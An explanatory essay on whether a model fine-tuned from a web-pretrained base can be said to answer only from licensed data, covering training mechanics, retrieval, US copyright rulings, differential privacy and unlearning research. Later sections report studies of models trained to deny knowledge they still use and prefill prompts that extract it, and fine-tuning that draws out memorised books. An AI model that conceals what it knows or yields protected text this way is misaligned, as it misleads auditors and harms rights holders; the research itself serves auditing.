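# Verifying that a fine-tuned model draws only on approved data

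## The claim, and how a fine-tuned model comes to know what it knows

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous, loosely sorted body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they or someone else train it further on a smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Whoever does the fine-tuning can normally list everything in that smaller body, and firms sometimes tell customers that the finished model answers only from it, for example only from licensed books or vetted clinical guidelines. It is unclear whether this can be true of a model that has been pretrained on other text, or what evidence would show it.

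A hypothetical firm sells software to maintenance engineers. It downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that make it run, so that anyone can use or alter it. The developer pretrained the model on web text. The firm fine-tunes it on 50,000 technical manuals, all licensed from the manufacturers, and tells customers that the product "draws only on licensed data". An engineer asks for the tightening torque of the casing bolts on a certain pump, and the model answers 45 newton-metres, a figure that appears in one of the licensed manuals. If the pretraining text also included a scan of that manual, posted to a web forum in 2014 without permission, the answer could have come from either copy.

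The downloaded model is the *base model*. The 50,000 manuals are the *approved data*. Everything else that may have shaped the model, above all the web text, is the *excluded data*, so called because the firm's statement excludes it, even though the developer did use it. An *isolation claim* is the statement that a model's outputs depend on approved data and not on excluded data. Most customers would understand the firm's sentence as an isolation claim.

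### How text becomes parameters

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have from under a billion to more than a trillion of them. The calculation takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

Training adjusts the parameters so that these probabilities fit real text better. Suppose a training document contains the words "tighten the bolts in a crosswise pattern", and the model, given the text as far as "crosswise", assigns "pattern" a probability of 0.20. The penalty for that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.90 the penalty would have been about 0.11. The *loss* is the average penalty over a stretch of text of T tokens:

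L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and xₜ for the token at position t. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. (The methods in everyday use refine this rule without changing its principle.) Pretraining repeats the step a very large number of times, on a fresh batch of text each time.

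When people say that a model "knows" the torque of a bolt, they mean roughly that, after these steps, it assigns a high probability to the right number when asked. The model has no entry for the pump and no record of which document changed which parameter. If the forum scan was in the web text, training on it adjusted the same parameters as training on millions of recipes and football reports.

There is a further complication, which matters a good deal for the firm. The gradient depends on where the parameters already are. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters, θ_base, and adds up a series of steps:

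θ_final = θ_base − η Σ ∇Lₛ(θₛ)

where s counts the fine-tuning steps, Lₛ is the loss on the manuals in that step's batch and θₛ the parameters at that moment. It is tempting to read this as a ledger, with web text in the first term and manuals in the second. But every gradient in the sum is a correction to a model that pretraining produced. If the base model already gave 45 newton-metres a high probability because of the forum scan, the licensed manual produces almost no gradient at that token, and so almost no change. Somebody who subtracted θ_base from θ_final would have a list of corrections, which cannot answer questions by itself.

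### How small the fine-tuning set is

Fifteen trillion tokens is a reasonable figure for the pretraining of a recent open-weight model. If a manual runs to 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, then 50,000 manuals come to one billion tokens. The approved data is then about 1/15,000 the size of the pretraining data. If pretraining took 15,000 hours on some set of machines, which is about twenty months, the same machines would get through the manuals in an hour, or three hours if the firm trained on them three times.

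Token counts do not measure influence. Fine-tuning comes last, and its effect on a model's behaviour can be large for its size. The manuals may also contain more about this make of pump than the whole web does. But a billion tokens of manuals can hardly supply everything else the product needs, such as the ability to understand an engineer's badly typed question. A common rule of thumb allows about twenty training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the manuals would be enough for a model of about 50 million parameters, one-thirtieth the size of the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019. The firm therefore started from someone else's base model.

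### Adapters, experts and retrieval

Three common techniques make the approved data look more separate than it is, so it is worth seeing what each one does.

Many firms fine-tune with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, because it is cheap. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. One such matrix W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million parameters. Under LoRA the firm leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 parameters, under one percent of W. Where the base model computed Wx from an input x, the fine-tuned model computes

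Wx + BAx

The firm can store A and B in a separate file, and it could truthfully say that it trained the numbers in that file only on licensed manuals. But the file is useless without W, and W was used to compute every gradient that shaped it. Removing the adapter restores the complete base model.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of parameters with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer outputs a weighted sum of the chosen experts' results. This saves computation because most experts are unused for any given token. In ordinary training, nobody assigns data to experts. The router is trained on the same loss as the rest of the model, any expert may receive tokens from any source, and all tokens pass through the layers in between. A firm therefore can't rely on switching off experts to remove what the model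 learned from unlicensed data, though the name might suggest that one expert holds the material on pumps and another the poetry. Researchers can build models whose parts correspond to sources of data, but only by designing them that way.

Retrieval requires no training, so the model's parameters don't change. When the engineer asks about the pump, a search program finds the best-matching passages in the 50,000 manuals and gives them to the model along with the question. This has the advantage that the firm can show the customer the page. But the answer still comes from the pretrained model. If the manual gives a torque for dry threads and the engineer has oiled them, the model might well add that he should reduce the figure by about a quarter. No licensed page contains that advice, which came from the model's parameters.

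### Three claims in one sentence

"Draws only on licensed data" could be shorthand for any of three statements.

- The developer trained the model from scratch on approved data only. If this *from-scratch claim* is true, there is no excluded data for the outputs to depend on, except in the awkward case where the approved data contains text that another model wrote after learning from the web. Checking it means checking the whole list of training data. The invented firm cannot make this claim.
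- The firm fine-tuned the model on approved data only. This *fine-tuning claim* is true of the invented firm, and it could prove as much with its licences and a trustworthy log of the fine-tuning run. The claim covers one part in 15,000 of the text that the model has learned from.
- The model answers only from approved documents that a retrieval system supplies. This *retrieval claim* concerns each answer as it comes, and a reader can test it by holding the answer against the passage. It fails whenever the parameters contribute something of substance, as with the oiled threads.

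Only the from-scratch claim implies the isolation claim. Problems arise when a firm has good evidence for the fine-tuning claim but words it so that customers hear the isolation claim. This need not be dishonest, because someone who spent months negotiating 50,000 licences will naturally think of the product as made from those manuals.

### Who needs the claim to be true

Rights holders want to know whether a product was built using works that nobody paid them for. Firms in regulated trades, such as aircraft maintenance or medicine, may have to trace an instruction to a current, approved document, so a correct answer is of limited use to them if they can't trace its source. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know whether a model really lacks knowledge it supposedly never learned, such as a piece of virology or a method of cyberattack. Licensing doesn't matter to them, because a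 fact is just as dangerous when it comes from a licensed textbook. Certification schemes and disclosure laws for training data mainly serve the first two groups.

US law on AI training is unsettled, and it changed considerably in 2026. Most of the argument is about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. On September 29, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up that had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to help train a search engine. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). That article is a report from Reuters, which is owned by Thomson Reuters, the winning party.

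In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains for the court that Ross's program answered lawyers' questions only with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, in which nobody holds copyright. The protected material was used in training. A contractor had written some 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages that answered it well or badly, and the drafters had based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write. Ross still lost, even though something very like the retrieval claim was true of its program, since every word a user saw came from a copyright-free source. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and held that using the headnotes to build a direct competitor was not fair use. It reasoned that training was only an intermediate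 step towards that product and that the use was "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

The proof in that case came from the training documents, which the trial judge could read, and not from the model's behaviour. He compared memos, headnotes and opinions, and found 2,243 headnotes where the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. A customer of the invented firm cannot read the base model's web text, and the firm itself may not be able to either.

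It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. It does not bind courts outside the Third Circuit, and the judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, although copyright lawyers expect pending suits to provide early tests of the judges' reasoning, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger. Under that rule, copyright does not protect a wording when there are very few ways to express the idea, as is the case for many sentences in technical manuals.

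The main case on generative models is the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, which joins suits by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others. The defendants argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. In September the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, and the US government is among those backing fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new suits that month.

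How a developer obtained its data can matter as much as how it used them. In July a federal judge gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Another judge had found earlier in the case that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). On that reasoning, the forum scan of the pump manual could be a problem for whoever collected it, even if training on it was lawful.

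The torque figure is probably safe to repeat, since copyright protects expression, not facts. Experts who spoke to Law360 for *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* made the same point about journalism, saying that publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that chatbots dilute the market for human work. A rights holder may therefore care little whether "45 newton-metres" came from the web, but for an evaluator worried about a recipe for a pathogen, the source of the information is the main concern.

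A win for OpenAI before Judge Stein would reduce the legal risk from the web text in the base model, but it would not make true the invented firm's claim that its product "draws only on licensed data". Customers who paid extra for such a product could still complain that they didn't get one, and the firm would then have to show what its model's answers depend on.

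## What it can mean for an output to depend only on approved data

The firm's customers could mean several things when they ask what the pump answer depends on. Some would want to know whether anybody trained the model on the forum scan. Others would want to know whether the model would have answered differently without the scan, or only whether the product repeats material that it should not. The isolation claim means something different for each question, and a model can satisfy it in one sense while failing it in another.

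Most exact versions compare the model with a *reference model*, meaning one trained in the same way but without the excluded data. Training involves chance, such as random starting values for the parameters, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and the comparison has to be between probabilities over many runs. The definition must also specify what "in the same way" means. If the firm removes the web text and keeps only the manuals, the reference model could be as large as the original or have only the 50 million parameters that the manuals could support. The firm could build either one in a few hours, but neither would be much use. If an evaluator wants to leave out only the virology, the reference model would be about as good as the original at everything else, but building it would mean repeating nearly all of the pretraining.

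### Four readings, from strict to loose

*Provenance* is the strictest reading. It requires that nobody ever updated a parameter on excluded data:

θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − η ∇L(θₛ; bₛ), with every batch bₛ taken from the approved data

starting from random values θ₀. This is the from-scratch claim, applied to each parameter. It concerns the model's history, which the finished parameters do not record (in principle, different data could even lead to the same parameters). It also passes over things that are not parameters. Developers build a tokeniser, the table that cuts text into tokens, from text as well, so a firm that borrows one takes a little from whatever text its makers used.

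*Counterfactual independence* concerns what the model would have done. Write p(S|x) for the probability that the model's answer to a prompt x falls in some set S of possible answers, and ref(S|x) for the same probability under the reference model. Exact independence means that the two are equal for every x and S. The approximate version allows a gap:

p(S|x) ≤ e^ε · ref(S|x) + δ  and  ref(S|x) ≤ e^ε · p(S|x) + δ

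Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for rare cases in which the ratio is larger. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time can have a probability of at most about 11%.

These inequalities come from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from personal data without revealing anyone's record. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues adapted them to deleting training data in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). In *certified removal*, a developer alters a trained model until nobody can reliably tell it from one that never saw the deleted item. This definition compares the models themselves, while *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives a version that compares their outputs and covers a whole set of deleted documents at once, which is closer to what an isolation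 claim requires.

A model can be counterfactually independent of data it was trained on. Guo and colleagues show this for least-squares regression, the ordinary fitting of a line to points. One correction step after training produces exactly the line that would have been fitted without the removed points, so ε = 0. However, their guarantees are for linear models, and a language model is not linear. They also warn that it is not enough for the corrected parameters to be *close* to the reference model's. In their example, each data point has its own parameter, which stays at exactly zero unless that point was in the training data, so even a value of 0.001 reveals that the point was used.

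*Bounded similarity* drops one of the two inequalities. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call their version near access-freeness. They compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given copyrighted work, and require for every output y that

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

where k is a number of bits. The model may give any answer less often than the safe model does, but not more than 2^k times as often. In the simplest scheme there is one safe model per work, trained on everything except that work. The authors also suggest training the safe model on a small "golden dataset" of licensed or uncopyrighted material. An isolation claim needs something like this last choice, with the reference model as the safe one, because a model that has missed a single manual has still read the rest of the web.

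*Behaviour* is the loosest reading. Let K be the answers that state excluded content, and Q the questions that somebody puts to the model. Then

p(K|x) ≤ τ for every x in Q

with τ a small number such as one in a thousand. A firm can achieve this by training the model to refuse, or by filtering its output, and leave everything it learned in place.

Provenance implies exact counterfactual independence if the reference model shares the tokeniser and settings, because the firm's model is then itself a reference model. Counterfactual independence with δ = 0 implies bounded similarity, averaged over training runs, with k about 1.44 times ε (the factor converts powers of e into powers of 2). Bounded similarity implies the behavioural condition only if the reference model itself seldom states the content in question.

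### What the bounds guarantee

Differential privacy usually comes as a bound per document. Suppose a developer trains with ε = 0.1 per document, and 1,000 documents contain some fact. Taking away one of them changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^0.1. Taking away the next allows another factor of e^0.1, and so on down to a model that saw none of them. The factors multiply:

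(e^0.1)^1000 = e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43

If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time, the upper limit on the real model's probability passes 100% at the 47th document and guarantees nothing from then on. The δ allowances also accumulate, and after 1,000 steps they exceed 1 for any practical δ. To keep ε = 1 across all of the invented base model's web text, split into 1,024-token sequences, the developer would need an ε of about 7 × 10^-11 per sequence.

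Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, under such a bound. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each 1,024-token sequence, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The guarantee counts repeated sequences separately, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that in practice the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The protection reduced performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, while a comparable model without the protection scored 40%.

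Google tested about a million samples of training text and found none that VaultGemma could complete word for word. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for a model twice its size that Google had trained on the same mixture without differential privacy. This does not contradict VaultGemma's guarantee, which weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 10 for text that occurs five times, so the five copies together can make an output about 22,000 times more likely. Outsiders cannot tell how many copies of each passage were in Google's own data.

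A model can fail to learn a fact even when its privacy guarantee is too weak to rule out learning it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, even though the guarantee for all 60 copies together is only ε = 60 × 13 = 780, which rules out practically nothing.

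Under bounded similarity with k = 20, the real model can be at most about a million times more likely than the safe model to produce a given output. A passage with a probability of 2^-60 under the safe model can rise to 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, so a billion attempts would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of producing it. But if the safe model, asked for the torque, guesses 45 with a probability of 1%, the bound lets the real model say 45 every time, because a million times 1% is far above 1. The bound restricts only outputs that the safe model would produce less than once in a million tries, which include long passages but very few short facts. Vyas and colleagues intended this, arguing that a few leaked bits can be a serious breach of privacy but are unlikely to amount to a copyright violation.

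The bound also applies to one answer at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy it and still reveal its entire training set. His construction compares the model with a safe model that outputs random bits. With k = 20, the model can return 20 bits of the hidden text for each numbered prompt, so a page of 2,500 characters takes 1,000 prompts. Nobody would build such a model by accident, so the proof is more a criticism of the definition than a prediction about real models. There is some experimental support, though. Cohen reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models that used a near access-free method. Prompting repeatedly and keeping the best match raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64%, but Cohen cautions that their version of the method differed from the original.

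### Three hard cases

Provenance does not depend on the individual answer. Every answer from the invented firm's product fails this reading because the developer trained the base model on web text. The other readings, with the reference model as the safe one, give conflicting results.

| The model's answer | Counterfactual independence | Bounded similarity, k = 20 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "45 newton-metres", found in a licensed manual and in the forum scan | Passes if the reference model answers about as reliably | Passes | Depends on whether the tester counts shared facts as excluded |
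| "33 foot-pounds", found only on the web but derivable from the manual | Fails if the reference model cannot convert units | Passes unless the reference model almost never says it | Fails |
| A fluent reply to a badly typed question | Fails | Fails if the reply is long | Passes |

Suppose the product outputs 45 with probability 0.90 and the reference model does so with probability 0.30. The ratio is 3, or 1.6 bits, which is well within k = 20. Counterfactual independence also applies to the wrong answers, which have probability 0.10 in the product and 0.70 in the reference model. That ratio is 7, so ε must be at least 1.95. The product therefore fails a test at ε = 1 partly because it makes fewer mistakes, a difference few customers would complain about.

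A rights holder might complain even if the two models matched perfectly. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object to near access-freeness because you can't defend copying from one person by saying you would otherwise have copied from someone else. Cohen agrees with them on the law. If a passage occurs in both the approved and the unapproved data, the approved copy shows only that the firm could have done without the unapproved one.

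The foot-pounds example shows that an answer can follow from the manual even if a model trained only on the manuals wouldn't give it. Anyone with a conversion table can get from 45 newton-metres to 33 foot-pounds, but a small model that has read nothing but manuals may well get it wrong. In that case, the product's correct answer depends on arithmetic learned from the web. With dangerous knowledge, an output can instead satisfy the strictest reading and fail the loosest, since a model trained only on approved data might work out a hazardous procedure from approved textbooks.

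Under bounded similarity, a model's better grammar alone can use up the allowance. Vyas and colleagues trained language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on the same kind of text, and their average losses per token were 3.87 and 3.2. Over a 60-token reply, that gap adds up to at least 40 bits. The firm's product and its tiny reference model would surely differ more, so a polite paragraph about bolts could exceed k = 20 without containing any facts from the web. The same paragraph would pass easily against a safe model trained on all but one document of the web, because that model would have learned its grammar from the other documents.

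### Why the strict claim is false of an ordinary fine-tune

The strict claim is that the outputs do not depend on excluded data at all, in the sense of either provenance or counterfactual independence with ε at or near zero. The argument against this claim applies to any model fine-tuned in the usual way from an unrestricted base model.

1. *The base model's parameters depend on the excluded data.* This is hardly open to dispute, and it already settles the matter for provenance.
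2. *Fine-tuning carries the dependence over.* It starts from θ_base and computes every correction from there. A procedure that erased the earlier influence is conceivable, as the regression example shows, but ordinary fine-tuning contains no such step. Adding differential privacy does not supply one. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data exposed and can create a "false sense of security". Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, with and without privacy and had it write articles on topics from its pretraining data. The two versions did not differ significantly in accuracy.
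3. *The dependence reaches the outputs.* This premise is empirical. It would be false if the fine-tuned model happened to answer every prompt just as the reference model would. One prompt is enough to show otherwise. If the product names Lisbon as the capital of Portugal with a probability of 0.99, and a model raised on pump manuals does so once in a thousand tries, ε is at least 6.9. A firm could block questions about Portugal, but it would still have the badly typed ones about pumps.

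Together these premises rule out the strict claim. The only real way to dispute the third is to say that the product is no better than what training on the manuals alone could have produced, but then the firm had no reason to start from a base model.

### The reply that only facts and wording matter

A firm could reasonably answer that its customers want to exclude particular content, such as a passage from an unlicensed book or a figure from an unvetted website, and don't mind where the model learned general skills such as punctuation. On this view, the firm should claim only that the model outputs no fact or passage that it learned solely from excluded data.

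This is a better claim, and it may be nearly enough for rights holders, since nobody owns general skill. But it is hard to apply to the engineer who has oiled his threads. "Reduce the torque by about a quarter" is a specific instruction that could damage a pump if it is wrong, but it is also the sort of rule of thumb that makes up an engineer's general competence. The firm will be tempted to call it skill, but it will count as content to a customer who must trace every instruction to a current document.

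The narrower claim is also hard to test, because each fact would need a safe model trained on everything except the documents containing that fact. Vyas and colleagues have a method that needs fewer models for passages that occur in at most m documents. They split the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each, so at least one model is trained without the passage. A passage in one document requires two models. For a fact that appears on 1,000 web pages, the same method can require 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data.

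For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, I think the reply mostly fails.

The excluded content might be a few hundred papers on making viruses more transmissible, while the skill includes all the molecular biology the model learned from the rest of its training data. A model with enough of that skill may be able to reconstruct what the papers contained, even if every specific fact from them were removed.

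### The quarrel over copyright and privacy

Much like the firm, copyright law distinguishes protected wording from facts and ideas, which are free to use. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that definitions in the style of differential privacy draw this line in the wrong place, restricting some material that copyright leaves free and allowing some that it protects.

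Such definitions are too strict because they limit all influence from a work, including influence that the law permits or even encourages. Anyone may use works whose copyright has expired. A US court let CBS draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's books about the gangster John Dillinger because CBS used his theories and evidence, not his prose. Parody can be lawful even when it borrows the original's wording.

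They are also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 pictures from Lynn Goldsmith's portrait photograph of the singer Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures but not on the photograph could still produce an image that infringes Goldsmith's copyright. A test that removed only her photograph from the training data would not detect this infringement.

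Choosing the safe model more carefully does not obviously help. Suppose the safe model for a certain song was trained on the song and learned to produce only lawful parodies of it. Near access-freeness also compares the final model with the safe models for every other work. If one of those was not trained on the song, it will almost never produce the parodies, so near access-freeness requires that the final model almost never produce them either.

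Vyas and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their definition limits only a model's outputs, and they intended it to leave ideas free. Cohen accepts the criticism as a description of the law, but says it is a straw man to suggest that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying. Others can later improve conditions that are too strict, but conditions that are too lenient do not prevent copying, so he concentrates on the Goldsmith problem.

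Cohen borrows the idea of the clean room, a practice in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of a rival's product without seeing the product. For each copyrighted work, he imagines a training set without that work and everything that stems from it, which here would mean removing the photograph and all of Warhol's versions. A user is blameless to degree β if, working with a model trained on that set, she would produce something substantially similar to the missing work with a probability of at most β. A training method is clean if such a user's probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most some small κ.

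Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this when the dataset is "golden", by which he means that no more than one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. (Vyas and colleagues used the word for data that is licensed or free of copyright, which Cohen considers insufficient, since a licensed adaptation can still lead to unlicensed copying.) With N copyrighted works behind the dataset, the guarantee is

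κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

A user who wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying needs a β of about 7 × 10^-9 if there are 50,000 works, ε = 1 and δ is negligible. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person can achieve a β between 10^-6 and 10^-9, but concedes that nobody, including the user, can check this.

A definition that blocks facts as well as wording is too strict for copyright, but it suits the evaluator, who wants to block facts. The leniency worries her as much as it worries Goldsmith, because a dangerous method can reach a model through an approved review article that summarises an excluded paper.

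Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, though expensive, but that building one large enough for pretraining is "hopeless". The hypothetical firm might therefore be able to get his guarantee for its 50,000 licensed manuals, but not for the web text used for pretraining.

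## What fine-tuning leaves in place

Experiments since 2023 suggest that fine-tuning rarely overwrites most of what a base model knew. It mostly changes which knowledge the model expresses, and further training or a well-chosen prompt can bring out much of the rest. This matters for the firm's pump product, for which the strict isolation claim is false. Customers would have little to worry about if three passes through the manuals had overwritten most of the base model's other knowledge, including what it learned from web text.

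### What the loss rewards

The firm's fine-tuning minimises the average penalty over the tokens of the manuals. Take a piece of web knowledge that the manuals never touch, such as the probability that the model completes "The capital of Portugal is" with "Lisbon". Write x for the prompt and a for the answer. One training step changes the log-probability by roughly

Δ ln p(a|x) ≈ −η ∇ln p(a|x) · ∇L

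where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If sentences about pumps pull mainly on parameters that matter little to Lisbon, the result is close to zero. It can also come out negative, in which case the model gets slightly worse at capitals, or positive, in which case it gets slightly better. Any such change is a side effect, because no term in L depends on what the model answers about Portugal.

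Where the manuals overlap with what the model learned from the web, using that knowledge lowers the loss. For example, a manual that lists a distributor in Lisbon will probably mention Portugal a word or two later, and a model that already connects the two gets a lower penalty. Some developers also add a term that penalises departures from the base model's predictions, in order to preserve old knowledge. A term that penalised old knowledge would be a form of unlearning, and the firm would first have to specify what to remove.

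The updates are also small. Suppose the firm trains on batches of a million tokens, so one pass through the manuals takes 1,000 steps, and each step moves a parameter by about 0.00001. A typical parameter in a matrix with 4,096 columns might have a size of 0.02. If all 1,000 steps moved it in the same direction, it would change by 0.01, or half its size. If the directions were random, it would change by about √1000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0003, or less than 2%. Real runs fall somewhere in between. Small coordinated changes to billions of parameters can transform a model's behaviour, so this arithmetic proves little by itself, and experiments provide better evidence.

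### A thin change over old mechanisms

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies small models trained on artificial tasks whose solutions the researchers understood, then fine-tuned on different tasks. The original ability often seemed to disappear, but when the researchers looked inside the models, they usually found it intact under a "wrapper", their term for a minimal change that redirected the output. They could bring the ability back by removing a few parts of the network or by training the model a little further on a related task.

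Real language models show something similar. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box, and compared it with versions that others had fine-tuned, including on arithmetic. The fine-tuned versions were better at the task but used essentially the same internal circuit as the base model.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, varying the share of facts it did not already know. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it eventually learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. The firm trains on whole manuals, not question-and-answer pairs, so its product may learn at a different pace. Still, the result makes it less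 likely that a short fine-tune would replace one body of knowledge with another.

### Novels that came back

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each, and fine-tuned three models to reproduce the original text from the summaries. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and had them make 100 attempts at each excerpt. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a reproduced run of at least five words, excluding phrases that appeared in the summary.

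Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of about 7% and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on the novels of Haruki Murakami alone, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average coverage of 49% on 51 books by 32 other authors, and the longest passages they reproduced ran to more than 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain those books, so the text must have come from earlier training.

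Coverage overstates how complete the recall was. About 77% of the covered words in that test were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. However, controls for chance matches scored far lower, and some books were reproduced almost in full. In GPT-4o's output, long runs made up 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Two other sets of fine-tuning data matter most for the isolation claim. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, drew out long passages about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories in the same format drew out almost none. The difference is probably that the models had already seen Woolf in pretraining, so fine-tuning on her novels trained them to recall memorised text. A careful firm could well choose Woolf as approved data, and its model would then be more likely to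 reproduce excluded books. The same might happen with licensed manuals that also circulate on the web, although Liu and colleagues tested only books.

They also followed one model, Llama-3.1-405B, through its training stages. The base model's coverage reached 92%. In the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, which an outsider might easily have taken for forgetting. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

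### Knowledge behind a denial

A developer could also train the model to deny that it knows something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model that use a fact but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word that it never says. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third tailors its advice to a user of a particular sex but says it doesn't know whether the user is a man or a woman.

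The researchers then had a smaller model act as auditor and guess the secret, using various elicitation techniques. The best techniques were simply to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or to have it write the user's next message instead of its own. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's sex. They mostly failed with the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped. Reading the model's intermediate calculations also helped the auditor, but less.

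This is indirect evidence about pretraining, because the researchers put the secrets in by fine-tuning. They caution that secrets learned through longer, more complicated training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. The experiment shows that a model can consistently deny a fact that still shapes its answers. The researchers also failed to extract the secret word even though the model had learned it, so an auditor's failure to extract a fact does not show that the model lacks it.

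### Answers only from the supplied documents

The firm could fall back on the retrieval claim, that the product answers only from the pages that the search program supplies.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models take their answers from the retrieved passages. They picked answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeated the old value could not have taken it from the edited passages. Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters repeated the old value in between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest.

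The models also relied more on memory when the page looked wrong. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the date on the page had been changed by two to five years, and 17.6% of the time when it had been changed by more than a century. An engineer might want a product to correct for misprints, but someone who has to trace every figure to a current manual would not.

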